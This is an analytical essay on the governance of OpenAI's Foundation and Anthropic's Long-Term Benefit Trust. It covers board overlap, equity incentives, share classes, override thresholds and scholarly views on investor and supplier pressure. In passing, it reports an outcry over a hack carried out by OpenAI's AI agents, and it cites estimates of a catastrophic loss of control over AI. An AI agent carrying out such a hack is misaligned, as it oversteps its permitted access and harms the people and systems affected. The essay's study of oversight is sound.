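At the restructuring in October 2025, Altman and all but one of the Foundation's other directors also joined OpenAI Group's board. A year later, the Foundation had 11 directors. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* found that nine of them served on both boards, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, two finance executives who joined in July 2026. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, served only on the Foundation's board.

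OpenAI says that the overlap helps the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. A separate board might know little about the business. Even OpenAI's old board was so poorly informed that one director learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter. Two boards with different members could also spend months arguing while rivals moved ahead.

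The overlap nevertheless weakens the Foundation's main power. If OpenAI Group's board neglected the mission, the Foundation directors responsible for removing its members would mostly be those same members, who would have to conclude that they had failed. Their duties in the two roles also differ on matters other than safety, because the Group's board must weigh stockholders' returns.

To manage this, the California memorandum provides for annual training for directors who sit on both boards, given by OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer together with outside lawyers. Training may help a director who is unsure which duty applies, but it is unlikely to change how someone feels about a company they have spent years helping to build.

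If the directors are loyal mainly to the business, the Foundation's powers could even protect the company's leaders from everyone else. A board that outsiders can't replace can keep managers in their jobs as well as resist greedy investors. Not For Private Gain cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering similar powers as a defense against a takeover by Elon Musk.

Some directors also have business connections to OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and says that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. It also notes that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. These connections do not show that anyone voted improperly. But OpenAI Group's board decides for itself which directors count as independent, so outsiders have little assurance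 that it applies a strict standard.

Kolter is the clearest exception to the overlap. He directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Both states required the committee's chair to stay off OpenAI Group's board. He can attend all of that board's meetings but can't vote, so he can hear its discussions without taking on a director's duties to stockholders.

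Christiano joined him in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later went to work on AI safety for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the Safety and Security Committee and will attend the Group's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He kept his government job but recuses himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

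Christiano's appointment came about six weeks before a deadline in the California memorandum, which required that within a year "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means a director at the time of signing, a director already on both boards should have left OpenAI Group's. OpenAI added a new director instead. Delaware's announcement required only that two directors, including Kolter, serve on the Foundation's board alone. Even the report card, which is critical of OpenAI, accepts that Christiano's appointment met California's requirement. It describes the appointment as the bare minimum and suggests that it was partly a public relations move, since it followed an outcry over a hack by OpenAI's AI agents.

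Christiano's explanation gives little support to the idea that he joined to reassure people. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave subjective estimates of a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce it "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He also said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

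A director who says this in public would find it embarrassing to approve everything management proposes. Unlike most directors, he also has the technical knowledge to question test results. If he resigned in protest, many people would notice. But he has only one of the 11 votes on the Foundation's board, and any committee members other than him and Kolter also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

### The Foundation's stake in the company

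The Foundation's shares in OpenAI Group were worth about $130 billion in October 2025. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a $122 billion funding round that valued the company at $852 billion. If the new investors received only new shares and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion. This is an estimate because *Our structure* gives the stake only as of the restructuring.

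OpenAI says the stake benefits the mission because the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation can spend on its charitable work. The Foundation has committed $25 billion, starting with health and with making society more resilient to AI. But as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out, much of the Foundation's wealth exists only on paper. It can use its shares to fund this work only if someone will eventually buy them.

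The Foundation's directors therefore have a reason to protect the share price. If stopping a release cut the stake's October 2025 value by 10%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion, more than half of what it has promised to charity. The directors would not lose that money personally, so their conflict is milder than that of an executive with billions of dollars in shares. But it may be harder to notice, because a director who would be ashamed to risk a disaster for an investor's profit might risk one to help cure a disease.

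OpenAI's safety rule does not clearly prevent this. It forbids directors from considering stockholders' financial interests, and the Foundation is a stockholder. But directors must consider the mission, and OpenAI says the Foundation's charitable work advances it. A director could therefore describe the $13 billion as a loss to humanity instead of a stockholder's loss.

The Foundation's shares also give it a financial reason to be cautious, because it expects to hold them for many years and a disaster could destroy their value. Its incentives are better than those of an investor who plans to sell next month, but like any investor's, they don't reflect the full harm a disaster could do to the public.

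The Foundation's warrant complicates this. It is a contract that gives the Foundation more equity if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Such a rise from the $500 billion valuation of October 2025 would make the company worth over $5 trillion, even if it issued no new shares. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would encourage the Foundation to favor speed. But according to OpenAI, the warrant's value depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so reaching the target early brings no advantage by itself.

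A warrant can also reward risk. If the share price were certain to rise ninefold, the warrant would be worth nothing. If the price had an equal chance of rising eighteenfold or falling to zero, the average outcome for the shares would be the same, but the warrant could become very valuable. OpenAI has not published enough detail to show how large this incentive is compared with the incentive from the Foundation's ordinary shares.

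A stock-market listing would put a public price on the Foundation's stake every trading day. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing, which lets regulators review a company's documents before the public sees them. In November 2026, Brockman said OpenAI would go public "when we feel is the right time for us", Ryan reported in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. The Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reported that, by early December, the company still planned to list in 2027 but had not set a date.

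The Foundation would keep control after a listing as long as it holds the Class N shares, but a listing could change what the company's managers pay attention to. NTV, citing Bloomberg, described a memo in which Brockman told employees that public investors would examine OpenAI's business results more closely and that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. On the same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about 20% below its internal target for the quarter.

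## Anthropic's design: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with no controlling charity, and it relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose most of its directors. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME. Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board fired Altman. When worried investors and clients asked that weekend whether the same could happen at Anthropic, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not.

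### The designers' case

Anthropic's leaders thought the PBC form was useful but too weak. Anthropic explained in its 2023 announcement of the Trust that the form lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them answer to it, and that stockholders can still vote them out.

OpenAI had dealt with this problem in 2019 by giving investors no say over its directors. Anthropic wanted to depart less from the ordinary company structure. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, call the design an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". They were describing their own work as Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project.

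OpenAI's old board had to both guard its mission and run the company. Anthropic's design separates these jobs: the trustees guard the mission and choose directors, who run the company. Those directors have the same duties as directors of any other PBC, so they must weigh stockholders' returns even if the Trust elected them. The trustees have a similar obligation to see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission, so they are not supposed to fill the board with people who would ignore profit.

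This is meant to keep Anthropic attractive to investors, who can expect every director to care about the company's returns even though most directors are elected by trustees who will never share in them. The mission also has a majority behind it on the board, so four of the seven directors can vote down a risky release that a single sympathetic director could question but probably not stop.

The design works only if directors chosen by the trustees behave differently from directors chosen by investors, even though their legal duties are the same. They plausibly would, because the law gives a PBC's board wide discretion. Trustees can look for people who take the mission seriously and replace those who turn out not to. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (2023) predicted that directors, despite their responsibilities to stockholders, "won't easily forget those who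 nominated them".

### The trustees and their powers

Anthropic picked the first five trustees, and the trustees have since elected new members. Each trustee serves a one-year term. The first group included Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. It also included Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who now chairs the Trust, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on Anthropic's October 2026 filing.

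In January, Anthropic (2026) said that the Trust had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He is missing from at least one later list of trustees, so he may no longer serve. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

Anthropic wants the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to *Anthropic IPO* in Financial Express. Shah, Cuéllar and Bernanke have all led large institutions, but none of them is an AI researcher. This matters less than it would on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, because trustees judge people and leave test results to the directors. Still, a trustee who doesn't understand the tests will struggle to tell whether a director is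 asking management the right questions.

The Trust gained its power to elect directors in stages, which depended on how much time had passed and how much money Anthropic had raised. This gave investors and trustees a chance to see how the arrangement worked before the Trust could elect a majority of the board. In late 2023 the Trust could elect one of five directors, and the company expected it to elect three eventually. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust can elect four.

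The Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that it "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found that the powers in the 2026 prospectus don't include dismissal either. But the board can dismiss him, and the Trust elects most of the board. If the trustees lost confidence in him, they could try to persuade the directors they had elected to dismiss him, or replace those directors with people who agreed.

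This indirect route would probably take longer than OpenAI's board took to fire Sam Altman in 2023, and it would require convincing more people. It might prevent a decision as hasty as WilmerHale found that firing to be, but it might also be too slow to stop a model due for release the following week.

In April 2026, the directors elected by the Trust included Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and its president, who chairs the board and is the chief executive's sister. Trustees must have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect can have one, so the Trust could elect a founder. She may care about the mission as much as any trustee, but she can hardly be an independent check on a management team she helps lead.

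The Standard names three other directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither The Standard nor Financial Express says which seats the Trust filled. If Daniela Amodei still holds one of the Trust's four seats, the Trust has put only three people from outside the founding group on the seven-member board.

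### What the listing changed

Anthropic rewrote its voting rules before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It said in its prospectus that the result had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. It now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
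| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general stockholder matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which has the only share | 50.1% on general stockholder matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, with generally no other votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
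| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of issues | No |

"General stockholder matters" include electing the directors whom the Trust does not elect. The Trust fills four of the seven board seats, and Founder LLC, an entity whose members are the seven co-founders, can decide who fills the other three. If every owner of Class A shares voted against Founder LLC, they would still lose by 49.9% to 50.1%, so public investors cannot elect a director without the founders' agreement.

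The founders' lead is larger than this because they also own Class A shares. Financial Express lists about 1.7 billion for the seven of them, including some stock options and unvested shares. *Anthropic IPO*, Bercea's summary of the final prospectus, puts the total after the offering at 13.2 billion shares. Excluding Amazon's non-voting shares and those sold privately alongside the listing gives the founders roughly 15% of the Class A votes. Added to Founder LLC's 50.1%, that would give them nearly 58% of all votes. This is only an estimate, since other partners also hold non-voting shares.

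Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote, and a majority directs the Class F share. Any four of the seven can therefore decide how to use it, and Dario Amodei does not control the LLC alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, another Reuters story, contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk.

Founder LLC's 50.1% of the vote does not shrink when Anthropic issues more shares, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's protection against the removal of its directors weakens as its stake falls. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock, worth about $160 billion at the offering price. That is slightly more than the seven founders' combined stake, but all of Amazon's shares are Class N, and it has no general vote. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become Class A shares, which the buyer could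 vote.

Anthropic justified this arrangement in its filing by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have thought about the mission for longer than most investors, but unlike the trustees, they also have a very large financial interest in Anthropic. The company told investors that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, and that their votes could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or remove directors.

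The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts their combined stake at about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price. If they gave away 80%, they would keep $30 billion, or a little over $4 billion each. A 5% fall in the share price would then reduce what each founder keeps by about $200 million, compared with more than $1 billion if they gave nothing away.

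The pledge therefore weakens the founders' personal reason to favor revenue over safety, though $200 million is still a lot to lose. The founders still have the same incentive as the OpenAI Foundation's directors, because a higher share price means more money for causes they care about. The pledge also doesn't reduce their voting power. Class F votes don't depend on how many other shares the founders own, so they could give away nearly everything and still direct 50.1% of the vote.

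### Committees and the controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq, the exchange where Anthropic's shares trade, treats a company as "controlled" when a single holder or group has more than half the votes for its directors. Controlled companies are exempt from some of the exchange's rules on independent directors. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board.

Anthropic uses the exemption only for its nominating and corporate governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. All members of its audit and compensation committees are independent, as are most of its directors, according to Financial Express. The Trust's control has allowed Anthropic to put one of its managers on a committee that would otherwise have had only independent members. The trustees still decide who fills their four seats, but a nominating committee can influence which candidates they hear about.

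The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan runs a drug company, so he has experience deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell, and Liddell knows how government works. Neither has the technical background of Kolter and Christiano, who sit on OpenAI's equivalent committee. OpenAI's committee also has a written right to halt a release. Published accounts of Anthropic's filing don't describe such a right for its committee, so stopping a release may require a majority of the full board.

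### When the founders leave

The Class F share can remain in place after several founders leave. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins only once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then redeems the Class F share and the employees' Class E shares without payment at the end of the transition. The whole process takes about a year and a half.

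If only three founders were left, two of them would form a majority and could direct 50.1% of Anthropic's vote. Those two, who would together own perhaps 3% of the company, could then choose three of its seven directors.

Once the Class F share is gone, public stockholders will have the decisive votes on the seats that the Trust doesn't fill. They won't be able to fill all those seats at once, because the board will divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, with only about a third of directors up for election each year. Companies once used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually. Staggered terms could slow the Trust down too, unless it keeps its power to remove, at any time, the directors it elected.

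### Can stockholders still end the Trust?

Because the Trust was an experiment, its designers let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change or end it without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power. Morley and colleagues expected trustees to reach agreement with the board or with stockholders on most changes to the Trust. Anthropic calls the override a "failsafe", while critics call it a "kill switch". Its defenders see it as protection against trustees who might do harm.

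The override still existed a few months before the listing. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose paper Fortune (2026) reported on in June, described a Trust that a supermajority of investors could end. The threshold is less certain. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives two routes that it says applied until November 2025, a year before the listing. One required 75% of the voting power, excluding the Trust's stock and non-voting preferred stock. The other involved majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. The page is machine-written, so it is weak evidence.

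It is unclear whether the override survived the listing. The Standard reports that Anthropic's filing covers what happens if the Class T stock "goes away", to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. So Anthropic accepts that the Trust's power could end, but The Standard does not say who could end it or by what vote. Bercea's summary of the final prospectus doesn't mention an override.

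If Longterm Wiki describes the pre-2025 rules correctly, they can't have survived unchanged, because one of them relied on preferred stock and all five classes of Anthropic's stock are now common stock. A new version may have replaced them, but no public source establishes whether one exists or what its threshold is.

Whether a surviving override could pass without the founders depends on which votes count. If it is a general stockholder matter, Founder LLC has 50.1% of the votes, and nobody can reach a supermajority without it. If only Class A shares count, the founders have about 15%, and other stockholders could in principle outvote them. The table shows how much support an override would need at three possible thresholds.

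| Threshold | If the Class F share counts: Class A votes the founders must win, including their own | If only Class A shares count: support needed from other stockholders when the founders object |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% | 78% |
| 75% | 50% | 88% |
| 85% | 70% | All of them |

Even if only Class A shares counted, investors would find it very hard to pass an override without the founders. They would need 88% of all the shares the founders do not own, and many small stockholders never vote.

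If the Class F share counts in the override vote, the founders can protect the Trust from investors, but they also have most of the votes needed to end it. At a 75% threshold, they would need half of the Class A votes, some of which they already own. Big funds that dislike the Trust might supply the rest. The override began as an investor check on the Trust, but after the listing it may be mainly a threat that the founders can make.

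### A disagreement over a release

Take the earlier example of the three-month delay. Suppose that Anthropic's founders want to release the model and the trustees want to wait.

The trustees have no vote on the release. They can explain their concerns to the four directors they elected, but those directors must use their own judgment about what is best for the company. If all four decide to wait and a simple majority is enough, the board votes four to three to order the delay.

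A simple majority of the board may not be enough to pass some decisions. Before the listing, some matters could require the approval of 61% of the directors. Four of seven is 57%, so those matters needed five votes. The Trust's four directors could block them but could not pass them on their own. News accounts of the prospectus don't mention this rule, which may have ended with the listing.

If the rule remains, its effect depends on which proposal needs the five votes. If the board must approve a release by that margin, the Trust's directors can block it. But if managers can release a model without asking the board, the cautious directors would need the board to order a delay. If that order requires five votes, the other three directors could block it, and the model would be released.

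Daniela Amodei's seat could also change the result. If she is one of the Trust's four directors and votes with the other founders, the vote to delay the release fails three to four, even under a simple majority. The trustees could remove her and elect somebody else without asking the founders or stockholders. But they would have to do it during a dispute with her and her brother, and Anthropic could release the model while her replacement was still reading the test results.

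Suppose the trustees act in time and the board orders the delay. Founder LLC could replace the three directors it elects but not the Trust's directors, so the vote would still be four to three. The founders also could not simply use their 50.1% to take away the Trust's rights. In Delaware, a charter change normally starts with the board, where the Trust has a majority, and needs separate approval from any class of stock whose rights it would harm. If Dario Amodei refused to carry out the delay, a majority of the board could dismiss him, unless that also required five votes.

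Under these rules, the Trust wins if its four directors agree, it acts before the release, and four votes are enough. The founders win if the board needs five votes to stop them, or if an override still exists and enough stockholders join them in using it. The founders could also threaten to leave. Their departure would eventually extinguish the Class F share, but it would damage Anthropic much sooner. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that the company wanted stability, but she thought a crisis like OpenAI's could still happen there.

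The structure is much stronger when the trustees and founders agree. Together they choose all seven directors, and neither group can lose its votes through new share sales. If both wanted the three-month delay, public stockholders could sell their shares or, in limited circumstances, sue, but they could not vote the board out. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned investors that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that reduced near-term stockholder value.

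### Doubts about the Trust's independence

Critics have long objected that Anthropic's leaders chose the first trustees, who were supposed to be independent of them. Trustees elect new trustees, and people tend to pick colleagues who share their outlook, so that first choice could shape the Trust for years.

Somebody had to choose the first trustees, however, and letting investors do it would have defeated the trust's purpose. Later appointees also include people such as Bernanke, whose reputation and career don't depend on Anthropic. The one-year terms are less reassuring, because while they let the trustees drop a colleague who is too close to management, they would also let a majority drop one who objects too often.

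For years Anthropic did not publish the agreement that governs the Trust, and critics complained about this secrecy too. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online essay, counted only three public sources of information about the Trust: Anthropic's announcement, the article by Morley and colleagues, and a report in Vox. It argued that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked, because stockholders could apparently overrule it on terms nobody outside the company had seen.

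In Anthropic's defense, private companies rarely publish such agreements, and it had disclosed in 2023 that the override existed. But the announcement did not give the share of the vote required, and a "failsafe" that needs 51% is very different from one that needs 90%. The prospectus has since made the Trust's right to a board majority much clearer. It is also better evidence than the announcement, because a company can be liable to investors for false statements in a prospectus.

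The listing raised a new concern among critics that the founders' votes could make the Trust less important. The trustees can elect directors, but Founder LLC has the largest say over everything else stockholders decide. The trustees also have few fixed rules to hold the founders to, especially since February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development.

Anthropic can reply that Founder LLC has no vote on the Trust's four seats and keeps the other three away from investors who might care only about returns. This is a benefit as long as the founders and trustees want the same thing. If they disagreed, any four founders could direct the Class F share against the Trust in any stockholder vote where that share counts.

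## The view that investors, partners and staff will defeat any design

Several legal scholars think the power to choose an AI company's directors matters less than it seems, because the company also depends on people who can withhold money, computing power or their own work. They expect guardians to do too little for the mission even if they are sincere and have every legal power they need.

### Amoral drift and the "superstakeholders"

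The idea of amoral drift comes from a 2017 paper by economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who wanted to explain why a listed company may behave worse than most of its stockholders would like. Suppose a company could earn more by polluting, and a bidder who intends to pollute offers $110 for shares that trade at $100. Someone with 50 shares gains $500 by selling, and knows that 50 shares will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds. Many stockholders who dislike pollution will therefore sell. Directors who want to keep control expect this, so they start polluting before a bidder appears.

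Hart and Zingales suggested taking power away from ordinary stockholders through binding charter terms, shares with unequal votes, or a board like a charitable foundation's. Anthropic and OpenAI have, between them, tried all three.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that these reforms protect AI companies from stockholders, when the stronger pressure on a private AI company comes from "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers who hold large claims on the company's future profits and also provide something it can't do without. An engineer or a cloud supplier who dislikes a decision can stop the work, while a stockholder can only vote or sell.

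Staff and suppliers have reason to prefer caution until the company pays them partly in shares. An engineer on a fixed salary gains little if a risky release triples the company's value, and may lose their job if it goes badly. A supplier owed a fixed fee mostly wants the company to survive and pay. Young companies often pay partly in shares because they have little cash. OpenAI's employees sold some of their equity in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

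Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI and its main supplier of computing power. Much of its investment is believed to have been credits for its cloud service. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft's share price fell when the board fired him.

The chapter offers its account of the firing as speculation, and its main evidence is the employees' letter. But the mechanism requires only that the people a company most needs to keep also have the most to gain from its growth, so it doesn't depend on anyone at OpenAI being greedy.

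### Where each party gets its leverage

Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* examines the kinds of power that a company's charter doesn't record. Investors gain such power by paying in stages. A startup that needs $100 million might receive $20 million now and have to ask again in a year, when it has nearly run out. Its investors can then attach conditions, such as an earlier release date. If they refuse to pay, other investors will wonder why, so the startup may struggle to raise the money elsewhere.

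OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, and The New York Times reported that the investment would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years. OpenAI would then have to repay the money, which a company does not have to do when it sells stock. The following spring, SoftBank said it could cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

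OpenAI could set unusual terms in 2019 partly because investors were eager to back its founders. Weiss argues that investors gained more power to demand changes as OpenAI's need for capital grew.

Technology partners supply computing power and data as well as money. According to figures Weiss cites, deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups in 2023. These investors often care less about the return on their shares than about early access to technology or sales of their own cloud services. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, only 11% put financial returns ahead of such strategic goals.

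Capping investors' profits did little to protect OpenAI's mission. If its cap was the maximum of 100 times its $13 billion investment, Microsoft could have earned $1.3 trillion before reaching it, according to the Harvard chapter. The cap also did not limit what Microsoft could earn by selling services built on OpenAI's technology.

Founders are powerful because they are hard to replace. They know the technology better than any outside director, and staff and investors may have chosen the company because of them. A founder who threatens to leave over a safety policy can endanger a company as much as an investor who threatens to stop funding it.

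Weiss uses an example to show how a perfectly public-spirited guardian could still give in to an investor. A startup could add a safety feature that would raise its product's net value to society by 10 units but lower its profits. The startup's only investor threatens to withdraw, which would close the company, unless it releases the product immediately. The result depends on how good or bad the product is without the feature.

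| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | Guardian's choice without pressure | Guardian's choice under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Don't release | Don't release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature, then release | Refuse, and the company closes | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature, then release | Release without the feature | 10 |

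In the last row, the guardian gives in because a less safe product is still better for society than no product. This isn't evidence that the guardian is corrupt, and appointing a more devoted one wouldn't help. Weiss says only a "fundamentalist" about safety would resist this pressure, and that a fundamentalist would also block products that do more good than harm.

But the example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat, destroying its own stake to avoid a modest loss of profit. A guardian known to be stubborn could refuse and might well get both the feature and the money. Threats work best when the people making them have somewhere else to go, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, when they could go to Microsoft. This supports the Harvard chapter's view that staff and suppliers can be more dangerous to a mission than investors whose money is already in the company.

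### When the owner simply refuses

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had negotiated with Google for years over a more independent legal structure. They had considered a form that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks without agreeing to a new structure.

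DeepMind had no board of guardians with power over Google, which owned the laboratory and paid for its research, so nobody at Google had to pressure one. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in charge of the combined group.

DeepMind's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether guardians with real legal power can resist pressure. It is better evidence that founders can bargain for independence most easily before they sell, while a buyer still has to persuade them. After the sale, DeepMind's founders could threaten to leave, but they could not take the laboratory or its computers with them.

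### How large the pressure is at Anthropic

Investors who pay in stages currently have little leverage over Anthropic. The company had raised $141 billion before the listing and had spent very little of it, as thezvi notes. No single investor could now force a release by refusing to fund the next round.

Anthropic's reported loss also makes the company look more fragile than it is. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge. The operating loss, a better measure of what it cost to run the business, was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion.

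The bigger pressure comes from what Anthropic has promised to spend. The public prospectus redacts the total, but The Indian Express cites a tally by The New York Times of up to $807 billion for computing power, chips and data centers over the next decade. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating that figure as a fixed debt, because it combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen. It also cites an earlier Reuters report, based on a confidential version of the prospectus, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that was payable even if Anthropic canceled or did not use the capacity.

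According to the Reuters figures, Anthropic must pay about $414 billion whatever happens. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $41 billion a year, which is more than twice its rate of spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and about 60% of revenue at the third-quarter level. The actual payments will be uneven, but the comparison shows how much growth Anthropic has already committed itself to.

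Its customers have made no similar promise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time, so falling demand would quickly reduce the company's margins. In the example of the three-month delay, the board's members could work out from the accounts how many long delays the company could afford, without anyone needing to threaten them.

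Amazon closely fits the description of a superstakeholder. It is a large non-voting stockholder, and Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with it by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times's report on the prospectus. Anthropic would struggle to serve its customers without Amazon's computers.

Still, Amazon has less leverage than Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic also buys computing from other companies, including up to $120.5 billion from SpaceXAI. A supplier expecting payments until 2036 also has some of the same reason for caution as a lender, because it needs its customer to survive. Amazon would lose money on its shares if Anthropic delayed a model, but a disaster that ruined Anthropic would cost it both the shares and the contract.

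### What the critics propose

The Harvard chapter suggests that AI companies tie employees' pay to safety. A company could give employees more shares after three years if it met safety goals, and fewer if its systems caused accidents. Managers would have a strong interest in the result of any safety assessment, so the chapter recommends an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Trust. Some dangers may also take much longer than three years to appear, but employees would dislike waiting a decade for their pay.

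A company could also pay staff in cash raised through special debt. It might issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or take low-interest loans that convert into shares if it abandons them. Conversion would shrink existing owners' stakes, giving them a reason to defend the mission. The chapter's main concern is that few people would lend on these terms, and that a private startup can't reach the ordinary savers who might. Anthropic's listing removes part of that obstacle, but it comes too late to prevent superstakeholders from emerging, because buying out employees' equity would take nearly all the cash Anthropic held in June and raised in November.

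*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes changing corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board safety committee. The committee would have three independent directors with expertise in AI safety, who would commission regular audits, much as a listed company's audit committee oversees its accounts. Anthropic's safety committee would not qualify, because it has two members and neither is an AI researcher.

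Such a committee would help a board understand a doubtful test. It would do less to reduce the leverage Weiss describes, because three experts can't replace a cloud supplier or a departing research team. If the law required every competitor to have such a committee, investors would at least stop treating it as one company's handicap.

The law professors Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur object in principle to combining a charity with a business. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), they argue that OpenAI's charity lacks the openness and independence of a traditional one, while its business escapes the takeover threats and clear duties to investors that discipline an ordinary company. The directors who represent the public have no money or staff of their own, unlike the people who run the business.

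They argue that governments can either make a nonprofit's obligations truly binding, with independent directors and official oversight, or accept that these companies are businesses and regulate them through competition law, transparency rules and safety requirements. They point to Apertus, an open language model built by Swiss public institutions, as an alternative. Apertus shows that a public body can build a model. But the trouble with hybrids begins with the need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apertus doesn't face that need.

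Weiss is less hostile to these structures, calling them "very fragile" rather than defective. He advises policymakers not to treat them as a standard for other companies, and to ask who is "most indispensable to the startup's survival and success".

### Is drift inevitable?

The evidence is too thin to show that investors, partners and staff will defeat any design. All of these scholars discuss OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman in 2023, and Weiss himself says that two companies are too small a sample to judge the structures by. Ofir and Levine-Schnur's CLS Blue Sky Blog article says that the board reportedly fired Altman over his approach to AI safety. But WilmerHale's summary and Toner's own account point to a loss of trust instead, so the episode doesn't show how hard staff would have fought if the board had delayed a model.

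OpenAI's restructuring is a better test, because investors openly made their funding conditional on their demands and both sides had months to prepare. Investors got rid of the caps on their profits but not the charity's control, and the company continued to raise record sums. This suggests that funders can force a company to give up the protections that cost them most, and may tolerate the others. However, the charity would probably have lost control without the support of two state attorneys general.

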